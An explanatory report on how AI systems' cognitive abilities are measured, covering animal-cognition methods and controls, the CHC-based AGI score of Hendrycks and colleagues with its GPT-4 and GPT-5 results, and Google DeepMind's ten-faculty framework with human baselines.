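Eight of the fourteen abilities have no close match in the human lists, but five of those eight have one in the handbook. One of the five, "Attention and search", keeps its handbook title. These five may also have other sources, since planning, for example, is a standard topic in AI. The other three (communication, emotion and self-control, and metacognition) match no heading in either column, so they probably came from the AI lists. Another handbook would have given different matches. For example, Kaufman,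 Call and Kaufman treat communication as one of the major areas of the field in *The Cambridge Handbook of Animal Cognition*.

One advantage of the rule for separating abilities is that, unlike factor analysis, it doesn't depend on who takes the tests. An ability that every human has can still get its own heading, as long as someone can imagine a system without it. But the rule would allow a great many headings, since one can also imagine a system that recognises faces but not road signs. The list was kept short to make it manageable, which meant combining some abilities that the rule would separate. For example, it has only one heading for memory, though a system could conceivably have a vast long-term store and be unable to hold three items in mind.

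None of the fourteen definitions mentions object permanence either. The definition of planning includes understanding causality, but the list, like CHC theory, has no obvious place for the knowledge of solid objects needed to solve Guilford's painted block problem.

### From jobs to demand scales

Tolan and colleagues used the list to estimate which occupations AI research was likely to affect. Work tasks and AI benchmarks are hard to match directly, so they linked 59 work tasks to 328 benchmarks through the abilities on the list that each requires. Jobs don't typically involve playing Go, for example, but many require the memory, learning and planning that a program needs to play it well.

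Six annotators marked the abilities each work task required, discussed the results and marked them again. An ability counted if at least two annotators chose it. For writing letters, memos or emails, all six chose comprehension and expression as well as communication, and nobody chose anything else. Resolving conflicts and negotiating required seven of the fourteen abilities, including mind modelling and metacognition. AI specialists did the same for the benchmarks.

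Tolan and colleagues did not produce an ability profile of any AI system from these links. They counted how many benchmarks required each ability, to indicate where researchers were putting their effort, and did not use the scores. Hernández-Orallo explains that different systems held the leading scores on different benchmarks, and that nobody can meaningfully average 90% on an image-recognition test with 570 points in Pacman.

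Zhou and colleagues later adapted the list for ADeLe. They trace its "elemental" dimensions, which cover abilities rather than knowledge, to the same human, animal and AI sources. The demand scales they added made it possible to place a single system on each dimension. They also acknowledge that all such taxonomies are "culture-laden", partly because people have to be able to understand them.

### Animal tests for artificial agents

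Animal-AI is a virtual environment for giving animal cognition tests to artificial agents. An agent moves around a three-dimensional arena and earns rewards by reaching food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the 2019 version had 300 tasks in 12 categories. The categories included numerosity, tool use, delayed gratification and spatial elimination, in which the agent has to infer where the food is by ruling out other locations.

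Developers usually train a system on examples that closely resemble the test. The organisers of the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition held in the environment, instead gave them a "sandbox" arena where they could build whatever training course they liked. The organisers revealed the test tasks only after this training and allowed no more. An agent was in much the same position as a laboratory animal, which knows about walls and food from experience but has never seen the experiment. Hernández-Orallo warns that if such tests become common, developers could still tailor their systems to them.

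In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared AI agents with children aged 6 to 10 in this environment. The two groups performed similarly on basic navigation, but the children did better on more complex tasks, such as those that tested object permanence or required a detour. The agents' trouble with the harder tasks was more likely due to hidden objects and indirect routes than to poor steering, which should have hurt their performance on the easy tasks too.

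The result applies to agents built by 2022, most of which had learned by trial and error in simulated arenas, and it provides little evidence about current general-purpose models. But it shows why these categories might be useful. A test battery for adults would have had no items on object permanence, so it might have missed the largest differences between the children and the agents.

### Clever Hans and the need for controls

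Evaluators have borrowed methods as well as categories from animal research. In 1904 many German scientists believed that a horse called Clever Hans could do arithmetic, read a clock and identify composers, giving his answers by tapping a hoof. He could do this without his trainer present, which ruled out a hoax, and an official inquiry declared his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with questioners who did not know the answer, and with questioners whose faces Hans could not see. Hans failed in both conditions. He had been watching for small, involuntary changes in people's expressions and stopping his taps when he saw them.

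AI systems can succeed in a similar way. Hernández-Orallo describes the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. In "The jug didn't fit in the cupboard because it was too wide", a reader needs to know something about jugs and cupboards to tell which was too wide. Several systems did very well by exploiting statistical patterns in the wording, so their results provided little evidence about the common sense the test was meant to measure.

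The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wants AI evaluators to adopt the habits of people who study animals and infants. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a lecture at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, Mitchell sets out six principles: evaluators should watch for their tendency to see human traits in other things, design controls for alternative explanations, vary the test items, investigate how a system gets its answers, separate performance from competence, and study failures and publish negative results.

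Mitchell's example of the second principle is a dispute about infants. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched one puppet push a climber up a hill and another push it down. Almost all of them then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help others. In 2012 a second team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. When they made it bounce in the hindering scene instead, the infants preferred the hinderer, and when it bounced in both, the infants' choices split evenly. The first study's lead author replied in 2015 that the second team's puppets had not made the climber's goal clear. In 2024 researchers in 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment with many more infants and found no significant preference.

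It took seventeen years to get that far with one claim about one ability. AI developers replace their models much faster, so an evaluator can seldom settle such a question before the model is out of date. This is a practical reason to build controls into a test from the start.

Varying the test items is one of the easier controls. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave GPT models puzzles such as how *pqrs* should change if *abc* changes to *abd*. OpenAI's GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on similar problems. Mitchell and Lewis then rearranged the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, and told both people and models the new order. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse. Those models are now several generations old, but the same check works on newer ones.

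### Morgan's canon

When a control rules out one explanation but leaves several others, many animal researchers follow Morgan's canon, a rule from Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a founder of their field. Under this rule, they prefer explanations that involve "lower" mental faculties to those that involve "higher" ones when both are plausible. For example, they should not credit a crow with causal reasoning if it could have solved a puzzle through trial and error.

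Many philosophers reject the canon as a general rule. It is often unclear which of two faculties is lower, and different kinds of simplicity can favour different explanations. For example, chimpanzees' behaviour in social experiments could come from understanding what others see and know, or from learned rules about how others behave. A single rule is simpler than a theory of other minds, but defenders of the rule-based explanation have had to add a new rule for each new experiment, while one theory of mind accounts for all the results.

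According to work by Simon Fitzpatrick and Grant Goodrich that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Morgan based his canon on evolution rather than simplicity. He thought that higher faculties evolved from lower ones and must therefore be rarer in nature. This reasoning doesn't carry over to AI, because developers did not build language models by starting with the abilities of simple animals, and abilities that are basic in animals are not necessarily common in machines.

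Language models have trained on enormous amounts of text, which gives evaluators a different reason to be suspicious of impressive answers. Mitchell points out that a model may produce an answer by combining similar questions and answers from its training data, even if it has never seen the exact question. The first alternative to rule out for a language model is therefore recall, rather than trial and error, as it usually is for a crow.

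Some animal researchers, among them Alex Taylor, no longer rely on success alone. They look for "signatures", the patterns of errors, limits and biases that a particular mental process would produce. Mitchell's sixth principle leads to the same practice. In one study that Mitchell cites, GPT-4 made more errors when the correct answer was unlikely text than when it was likely text, although the tasks were otherwise equivalent. Someone using a general method should have found both equally hard.

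### The same task for different subjects

Controls mostly protect against giving a subject too much credit, but evaluators can also give too little. Piaget concluded that infants under about nine months lack object permanence because they did not search for a hidden toy. Many later researchers think that younger infants know the toy is there but forget about it or cannot coordinate the movements needed to get it. On this view, they have the competence but cannot manage the performance the test requires. In 2024, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found a similar gap in small language models, which assigned higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones but did poorly when asked outright which sentences were grammatical.

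*On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) proposes keeping the task the same for every subject and adapting the interface, which is how the subject receives the problem and answers it. Stephen Hawking would have done badly on an intelligence test that required quick speech, but nobody would have taken this as evidence of low intelligence. A fair interface must not add or hide information about the task.

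In practice, it is difficult to adapt a test for AI models without adding information. Mitchell's group tested AI models and people on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees examples of one coloured grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. People saw colours, while the models received each colour as a number. The numbers were supposed to be arbitrary labels, but Google's Gemini sometimes based its rule on their numerical properties. People looking at colours could not have done this, so the interface had added information by Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's standard.

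The group also asked for the rule in words. When OpenAI's o3 and two other models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. When the models received images instead, they solved far fewer puzzles, but they sometimes stated the right rule and then failed to work out the grid's dimensions. Accuracy alone would have overstated the models' reasoning in the first case and understated it in the second.

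A fair interface doesn't make a test valid. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe an earlier experiment in which people and simple learning programs did the same exercises through different interfaces, and the people did not clearly outperform the programs. Nobody thought the programs were as intelligent as the people, so the sensible conclusion was that the exercises did not measure intelligence properly. The same applies to conventional intelligence tests, since a small program written in 2003 scored relatively well on many of them.

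### Bodies and ancestors

An evaluator can define many of the abilities studied in animals by the information they require, which partly answers the objection that these categories suit only creatures with bodies. The objection is that navigation means moving through space and self-control means holding back an impulse, which a chatbot may not have. But finding the shortest way around an obstacle poses the same problem to a rat in a maze, an agent in a simulated arena and a language model reading a description of a floor plan. Hernández-Orallo's definition of sensorimotor interaction also includes virtual environments and actuators other than limbs.

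The way a navigation task is presented can change which abilities it tests. A written description of a floor plan may name every door and corridor, while a rat has to discover them, remember them and recognise them from the other side. A model that solves the written version has shown that it can plan a route, but not that it could find its way around a building. Hernández-Orallo also notes that many AI systems are not agents but components, such as image classifiers. For these, an evaluator should leave the navigation category blank rather than enter a zero.

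The second part of the objection is about ancestry. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor 6 to 8 million years ago, so when both use tools, it is reasonable to suspect that they rely on similar mental processes. This reasoning does not apply to a language model. But distantly related species can evolve the same ability independently. Cuttlefish appear to remember what they ate, where and when, as scrub jays do, although their lineages separated more than 550 million years ago. Both live with unpredictable food supplies. If the resemblance holds up, the category of memory for events is useful for describing two very different kinds of brain.

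The jay and the cuttlefish share an ability that they did not inherit from a common ancestor, but they still had similar problems to solve. Developers train language models mainly to predict text and to give answers that people approve of or that pass automatic checks. Such training might produce a memory for events or a grasp of other minds, because both help predict what people write, but it might also produce a substitute that works only in text. The philosopher Paul Griffiths argues that even in animals, showing that two species evolved the same trait independently takes a great deal of evidence, because researchers seldom know enough about the conditions in which it evolved.

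The categories are safer to use as a list of things to test than as a theory of how a machine works. If a child reliably looks for a toy hidden under a cloth, most people would expect the child to look for one hidden behind a cushion, because they know what children are like. An evaluator who sees a machine pass the first test has much less reason to expect it to pass the second, and so has to run both.

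## Human intelligence tests turned into an AGI score

In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues turned CHC theory into a score for AI systems. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its abilities. The standard is one person, not the combined knowledge of all experts. Kevin McGrew, one of the 33 authors, helped write the first formal definition of CHC theory.

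The score runs from 0 to 100%, where 100% counts as AGI. Each of ten domains contributes up to 10 points, split among narrower abilities. Reasoning gets no more weight than the other domains. People who reason well tend to do well on other cognitive tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not want to assume the same of AI systems.

### How a system earns points

For their definition, Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give sample items rather than a fixed set of questions. Evaluators judge whether a system can do each task, using the best tests available at the time. The definition can therefore outlast any single benchmark, but two evaluators can give the same model different scores.

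Only some of the tests have pass marks. A system gets two points for arithmetic if it solves more than 95% of the GSM8K word problems and has not simply memorised them. In science, the standard is the top grade in Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary-school students take for college credit. A system gets one point if it reaches that grade in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and two points if it does so in two or all three. To earn a point for speed, a system must be at least as fast as the average well-educated adult.

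Many points are all or nothing. A system earns four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact, if its hallucination rate on a set of short factual questions is below 5% without a search tool. A system with a rate of 6% gets none, the same as one with a rate of 60%. The two points for visual reasoning require a score above 80% on each of five benchmarks, one of which is telling the time from pictures of clocks. A system that excels at charts and mental rotation but misreads clocks gets neither point.

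### What changed from CHC theory

The ten domains correspond to the ten broad abilities defined earlier with sample tasks from the Woodcock-Johnson tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues changed some of the names and much of the content.

| Domain | Closest CHC broad abilities | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Comprehension-knowledge; domain-specific knowledge | Two abilities merged and organised mostly by school subject |
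| Reading and writing | Reading and writing | Kept |
| Mathematical ability | Quantitative knowledge | Renamed and split into five topics, from arithmetic to calculus |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Fluid reasoning | Renamed; theory of mind, planning and adaptation added |
| Working memory | Short-term working memory | Split into text, sound, vision and combinations of these |
| Long-term memory storage | Long-term storage | Kept; remembering a user's preferences added |
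| Long-term memory retrieval | Retrieval fluency | Renamed; avoidance of hallucination added |
| Visual processing | Visual processing | Kept; making images and videos added |
| Auditory processing | Auditory processing | Kept; quality of the system's own voice added |
| Speed | Processing speed; reaction and decision speed; psychomotor speed | Three abilities merged |

Several of the additions are abilities that adult intelligence tests rarely cover. One is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. It has no counterpart in the CHC abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, but Hernández-Orallo and Vold listed it as mind modelling. Another is knowledge of how solid objects behave, which is not a broad ability of its own in CHC theory. It appears twice, in a general knowledge item about what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete and in a visual processing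 task that involves judging whether an animated scene is physically possible.

Metacognition has no heading of its own, but the hallucination items partly test it. One is a question about Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, which never happened, so a system has to recognize that it has nothing to recall. A low retrieval score could therefore mean that a system lacks knowledge or that it cannot tell when it lacks knowledge.

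Kyllonen had suggested adding emotional intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues instead split social abilities among three domains, putting empathy under general knowledge, reading facial expressions under visual processing, and theory of mind under reasoning. A system with weak social abilities would lose a few points across these domains, and readers could not identify that weakness from the ten domain totals.

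They left out touch and movement because they wanted to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Smell, which is on the longer CHC lists, is also missing. The exclusion isn't entirely consistent, since sight and hearing each have a domain and one of the speed points is for moving a virtual mouse quickly.

### Reasoning items

Only two of the five reasoning abilities, deduction and induction, come from CHC theory. In one deduction item, Mark either went to the gym last night or visited his teacher. He would visit his teacher only if they had an appointment, and they had none. If he drove, he did not go to the gym. It follows that Mark went to the gym and did not drive. To get two points, a system must score 86%, the human level, on a benchmark of such puzzles.

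Induction is worth four points. The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, which uses the same kind of figure grids as the Woodcock-Johnson reasoning task. Hendrycks and colleagues keep two private sets of matrices and present each set in pictures and in words, with two points for each format. A system gets no points below the human median, half the points between the median and the 90th percentile, and all the points at the 90th percentile or above.

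A theory of mind item describes a can of Pringles with mouldy crisps inside. Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The system has to say whether she knows about the mould, which requires separating what it has read from what Mary could have seen. It gets two points if it matches human accuracy on two benchmarks, 87.5% on one and 85.4% on the other.

The planning item is a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik. The only direct flights are between London and the other two cities, and the traveller has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The stays add up to 16 days, so each travel day must count for both cities. The traveller therefore spends days 1 to 7 in Reykjavik, days 7 to 10 in London and days 10 to 14 in Bucharest. Planning is worth one point. Adaptation is also worth one point and is tested with the Wisconsin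 Card Sorting Test, in which the player sorts cards by an unstated rule, is told only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes.

### Working memory items

Two of the ten points for working memory are for text. The items are short tasks, such as alphabetizing the three nonsense words in a list of four words, or adding 40 to the list 10, 20, 30 and reversing it. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, already earned both points.

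The other eight points require sound, images or both. A system might have to say whether two sequences of five notes are the same, or repeat a sentence in a deeper voice and make it sound like a question. It might have to watch a video of a kitchen and say whether the stove is to the left of someone standing at the refrigerator facing the window. In the dual n-back test, it follows a stream of pictures and a stream of sounds at once, and reports whenever the current item matches the one two steps back.

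These items measure perception as well as memory. A system that cannot tell the notes apart will fail however good its memory is, and will score the same as one that heard the notes and forgot them. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their tests often combine abilities. Poor vision therefore lowers scores in several domains. A system that handles only text would lose about 30 points: all 20 for visual and auditory processing, eight for working memory and two for induction.

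### Why a long context window is not storage

The storage domain tests whether a system can learn something and still know it later. In one item, the system reads a new 3,000-word story and answers questions about its plot after 48 hours' worth of other experience. In another, it learns a made-up cipher by name and has to use it two days later. In a third, it hears that a user now weighs 160 pounds rather than 155 and has to use the new figure, unprompted, in a calculation a week later. Four of the domain's points are for associations like the cipher and the weight, three are for the gist of stories, films and past conversations, and three are for exact recall of things like phone numbers, word lists and diagrams.

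A model's context window holds everything it can take into account at once, including its instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. If a user gives a model the story on Monday and asks about it on Wednesday in the same conversation, the story is still in the window, and the model processes it again as it answers. The model itself hasn't changed since Monday, and if the user opens a new conversation, the story is gone.

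Hendrycks and colleagues therefore treat the context window as working memory and require every storage test to take place in a new session with external tools switched off. They also object on practical grounds that reprocessing a long record for every answer takes a lot of computation, that the model can miss relevant information in it, and that the method fails on tasks that build on weeks of experience. They would count as storage something like a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it learns.

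They take a similar view of retrieval from a database, in which software finds relevant documents and puts them in the context window. Reynolds's *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) criticises other parts of the framework but agrees on this point, describing both methods as ways to "fake persistence".

The boundary is less clear for a product that automatically saves notes about its users and consults them in later sessions. It could probably pass the items on a user's weight or a grocery list. The rule against external tools excludes internet search, but it doesn't settle whether a built-in file of notes is a tool or part of the system. An examiner testing a person's memory would take away their notebook. Someone choosing an assistant may not care where it keeps the grocery list, although notes are a poorer substitute for learning a skill than for learning a fact.

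### The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and its 2025 successor GPT-5. The numbers in brackets are the maximum points for each ability.

| Domain | Abilities | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense (2), science (2), social science (2), history (2), culture (2) | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words (1), reading (3), writing (3), English usage (3) | 6% | 10% |
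| Mathematical ability | Arithmetic (2), algebra (2), geometry (2), probability (2), calculus (2) | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction (2), induction (4), theory of mind (2), planning (1), adaptation (1) | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Text (2), sound (2), vision (4), combinations (2) | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations (4), gist (3), exact recall (3) | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency (6), avoiding hallucination (4) | 4% | 4% |
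| Visual processing | Perception (4), generation (3), reasoning (2), scanning (1) | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech sounds (1), speech recognition (4), voice (3), rhythm (1), music (1) | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Ten timed tasks, including reading, writing and arithmetic (1 each) | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from seeing and hearing, which the version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested could not do. Another 13 came from reasoning and mathematics. Neither model scored any points for memory storage, and both failed the hallucination test.

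GPT-5 missed 43 points, only three of them for reasoning. Two of those three were for induction, where it earned two of the four points available. That score could mean full marks on verbal questions and none on visual ones, or half marks on each. Developers would want to know which, because the first would suggest a problem with vision and the second a problem with reasoning.

### Evidence on newer models

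In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only these two models. Evidence about later models comes from other tests, few of which cover the domains where GPT-5 was weakest.

The clearest progress is in adaptation, where GPT-5 had scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues connect this ability with ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 unfamiliar game-like environments in which players must discover the rules without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a typical failure of two earlier models, which could beat a level without learning from it how the game worked.

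OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the same day, reports a score of 62.7% under standard conditions, which let a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, and it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Astra would very probably earn the adaptation point, although the test for that point is card sorting rather than ARC-AGI-3. The point would raise its AGI score by 1%.

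The mathematics score cannot rise, because GPT-5 already had all ten points. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, and credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems. Neither result affects the AGI score, which tests nothing harder than competition problems and university calculus. Astra also scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. That suggests better vision and pointer control than GPT-5 had, but the AGI score's point for pointer control depends on speed, which a success rate doesn't measure.

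It is harder to tell whether storage has changed. ARC Prize describes carrying lessons from one level to the next as continual learning, but a player does this within a single game. The storage items require a new session after days of other experience. The difference between Astra's two results also suggests that the model relied heavily on what its surrounding software saved.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, argue that ordinary research and engineering will close most of the remaining gap. Adam Khoja, who co-authored the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a system would score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later added a note to the essay saying that the latest models had made him more confident. A system with no storage cannot score above 90%, so a score of 95% requires at least half of the storage points.

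The score played little part in the debate over whether Astra was AGI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society points out that neither named a definition or a test. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also co-authored the definition, replied to Huang with ten tasks he had proposed with Miles Brundage. An AI would have to complete at least eight of them. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticises Marcus for setting aside his own definition and for using several tasks that look more like superintelligence.

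Others pointed to shortcomings that would barely affect the score. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Ben Goertzel, an early AGI researcher, uses Astra and finds it lacks a creative spark. The part of the framework closest to creativity is fluency, which includes listing as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute. GPT-5 already had four of the six points for fluency.

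### No human sample took the tests

Hendrycks and colleagues did not give the whole set of tests to a group of well-educated adults, so nobody knows what such a person would score. Their pass marks come from different sources. Some are human averages on a particular benchmark, some come from students who chose to take an Advanced Placement exam, and others are round numbers such as 80% or 90%.

Many well-educated adults would fall well short of 100%. Someone at the 75th percentile on Raven's matrices would get half the induction points, and someone who had forgotten calculus would lose two points. One task is to produce a short video of a grizzly bear catching a fish, which hardly anyone could do. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that people need tools to make complicated images, but they include the task because they consider turning abstract ideas into pictures an important part of general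 intelligence today.

They also say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not just anyone with a degree. This standard is reasonable but higher than the one in the definition. A system could match a typical graduate in every domain and still score far below 100%.

The choice of comparison group can decide whether a system counts as AGI. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes an alternative from Google DeepMind that sets levels at the 50th and 90th percentiles of skilled people. Todd notes that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not people chosen at random. Matching a well-educated adult is easier than matching a specialist in the specialist's own field, but much harder if the system must do it across ten domains at once.

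### Points assigned by hand

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, credits this definition with fixing its ten domains in advance from an existing theory, CHC. A developer therefore cannot drop the domains in which a system did badly and declare success on the rest. But the audit separates the origin of CHC theory from later choices about how to adapt the tests, weight them and certify a result. The century of research behind the theory supports distinguishing auditory processing from reasoning, but not awarding three points for a natural-sounding voice.

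According to the audit, it is also unclear whether a system must use its abilities on its own initiative or may rely on a user's prompts. The same model could score higher when the evaluator writes careful instructions.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their tests vary in precision. They respond that anyone can grade a system and publish an estimate, and that readers can decide whether the grading was reasonable. This opens the judgements to challenge but does not show how much two careful graders would differ. The published totals of 27% and 57% have no margin of error, so a difference of two or three points between models would be hard to interpret.

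### Public tests and private ones

Many of the suggested benchmarks and exam questions are public, so the answers may have been in a model's training data. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions and using similar but different ones. They also treat most benchmark results as necessary but not sufficient for a point. Their own matrices are private, which makes them harder to memorise but prevents outsiders from repeating the induction test exactly.

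A related problem is that a system could answer the film questions without watching the film. To test memory for long videos, an evaluator might show a system *Wicked* and ask who took credit for making Nessarose levitate, but the plot of a popular film is described all over the internet. As with Clever Hans, a simple control would help, such as asking the same questions without showing the film or using a film that nobody has written about.

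The examples also favour systems trained on American English. They include American history exams, American current affairs and well-known American films. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adapting the tests to other languages and cultures.

### What ten points are worth

Speed counts for as much as reasoning, although Kyllonen had expected a computer's times on such tests to reveal little. Some of the values are odder. A pleasant, responsive voice is worth three points and theory of mind two. Planning is worth one point, the same as a task such as quickly closing browser tabs with a mouse.

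Reynolds objects that a system with 90% on speed and nothing on storage would get nine points for speed, though it could not retain anything from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly describe a system with an AGI score of 90% and no storage as having a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten domain scores along with the total. They defend equal weights as a way to reward breadth when nobody knows which abilities matter most in AI systems, but accept that other weights could be reasonable.

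A low total also doesn't mean a system is safe. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that can create a pathogen that could cause a pandemic and one that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids or banks. Neither would need a sense of rhythm, so a system that lost points for lacking one would be no less dangerous.

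## Google DeepMind's ten faculties and the comparison with a human sample

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework that would directly show how many adults a system outperforms, which the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues does not. The framework divides cognition into ten faculties and compares a system with a large group of adults on each one. Good tests were scarce for five of the faculties, so Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, held a hackathon to produce more.

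### Eight basic faculties and two composites

Eight of the faculties are basic. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that require several basic faculties to work together.

| Faculty | What it covers | Examples of narrower abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in information from images, sound and text | Judging depth; telling speakers apart |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | Pronouncing words clearly; controlling a mouse |
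| Attention | Focusing on part of the available information | Ignoring distractions; noticing an unexpected change |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Forming concepts; learning by watching others |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | Knowing facts; remembering to do something later |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Deduction; analogy |
| Metacognition | Knowing and monitoring one's own thinking | Estimating the chance that an answer is right; noticing errors |
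| Executive functions | Directing thought and action towards goals | Planning; suppressing a habitual response |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions to problems in particular domains | Applying a pattern to a new problem; working out causes |
| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately | Working out what others believe; negotiating |

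The composites partly address Elliott's concern that a system can have every ability a task requires and still fail to combine them. To solve a problem, a system has to represent it, recall relevant knowledge, set sub-goals, make a plan and carry it out. If a system does well on memory, reasoning and planning but badly on problem solving, an evaluator has reason to suspect that it cannot combine those abilities.

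Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. For example, a system that cannot plan will probably struggle with long tasks. But they acknowledge that researchers still need to demonstrate these links.

### Categories from the study of mental processes

CHC theory groups abilities whose test scores correlate across people. Burnell and colleagues instead started from research on how people perceive, remember and decide, which uses experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. They cite a 1980 study in which Neal Cohen and Larry Squire found that people with amnesia could still learn and retain a new skill. This is evidence that remembering how to do something is separate from remembering facts, and the framework lists the two separately under memory.

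One advantage of the list is that it includes abilities with no broad category in CHC theory. Attention is its own faculty, and object permanence comes under intuitive physics, which is part of problem solving. If a machine failed Guilford's painted block problem, an evaluator could test separately whether it understood how solid objects behave.

The disadvantage is that no statistical procedure determines the boundaries between faculties. Burnell and colleagues place fluid reasoning under problem solving rather than reasoning. They place working memory under executive functions because it coordinates memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. They note that some psychologists also count selective attention as an executive function, and that knowing one's own limitations could be considered a kind of world knowledge. Two evaluators could put the same test under different faculties and produce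 different profiles of the same system.

Burnell and colleagues describe the list as a starting point and expect AI systems to develop abilities that do not fit it, as some already have. For example, people perceive text through sight or touch, but language models receive it directly, as numbers that stand for short strings of characters. Burnell and colleagues count this as a form of perception and suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

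### Where world knowledge belongs

World knowledge is part of semantic memory, one of several kinds of memory in the framework. It includes common sense, such as knowing how objects behave, and specialist knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. The number of languages a system knows also counts as world knowledge, although understanding any one of them counts as perception.

Hendrycks and colleagues made general knowledge one of their ten domains and scored it separately from storing new memories. GPT-5 earned nine of the ten points for general knowledge and none for storing new memories. In Google DeepMind's framework, both would count towards a single memory score, so a system with encyclopaedic knowledge that forgets every conversation could score as average, even though its memory is very different from that of an average person. Evaluators can avoid this problem by publishing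 results for each kind of memory as well as for the whole faculty.

A good argument for putting knowledge under memory is that a separate category would give language models credit for knowing far more facts than any person, even if they are poor at acquiring new knowledge. But this arrangement makes some ordinary questions harder to answer. A school that wants to know whether a system is good at mathematics would have to look under reasoning for arithmetic and algebra, under problem solving for harder mathematical problems, and under memory for knowledge of the subject.

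Burnell and colleagues also separate learning from memory. They count it as a failure of learning when a system can recall old facts but cannot update them, and as a failure of memory when it loses something it had learned. They would measure how much a system remembers, how accurately and for how long. They do not divide memory into short-term and long-term, because they regard those as mechanisms of the human brain that may not be relevant to AI.

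### The same tasks for people and machines

The protocol has three steps: testing the system on a broad set of tasks, giving the same tasks to people, and combining the results into a profile.

Burnell and colleagues recommend that each task target a particular ability, so that a failure is easy to interpret. They want the questions kept private so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. They also want tasks that vary in difficulty and format. If a model does well on multiple-choice questions about other people's beliefs but badly when it has to explain those beliefs in its own words, the format may account for some of the difference.

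For the human baseline, Google DeepMind proposes a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. It sets this minimum because real-world tasks require knowledge that people usually gain in adulthood and through formal education. The participants should receive the same instructions, examples, response format and tools as the AI system.

Comparing a system with a representative sample of adults is much clearer than comparing it with an imagined well-educated adult, but it has limits. A representative sample of 1,000 adults contains few doctors, so a system could know more medicine than 99% of them and still know less than most doctors. The results also depend on which country the sample comes from, especially for knowledge of history and culture, and Burnell and colleagues do not specify one.

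Human baselines are also expensive. To set a baseline for ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and paid each $115 per 90-minute session, plus bonuses. At that rate, testing 1,000 people for one session on each of the ten faculties would cost $1.15 million. Each new set of questions would require new sessions, because people's scores on one set cannot serve as the baseline for another.

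### From raw scores to percentiles

Suppose 1,000 adults and an AI system take two tests of attention (all numbers are invented). In the first, they pick out target words from a noisy recording, for up to 50 points. In the second, they watch a long stream of images and report rare changes, and their score is the percentage of changes they catch.

| | Human average | Standard deviation | System's score | Distance from average |
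|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target words | 40 points | 5 points | 45 points | +1 |
| Rare changes | 70% | 10% | 55% | −1.5 |

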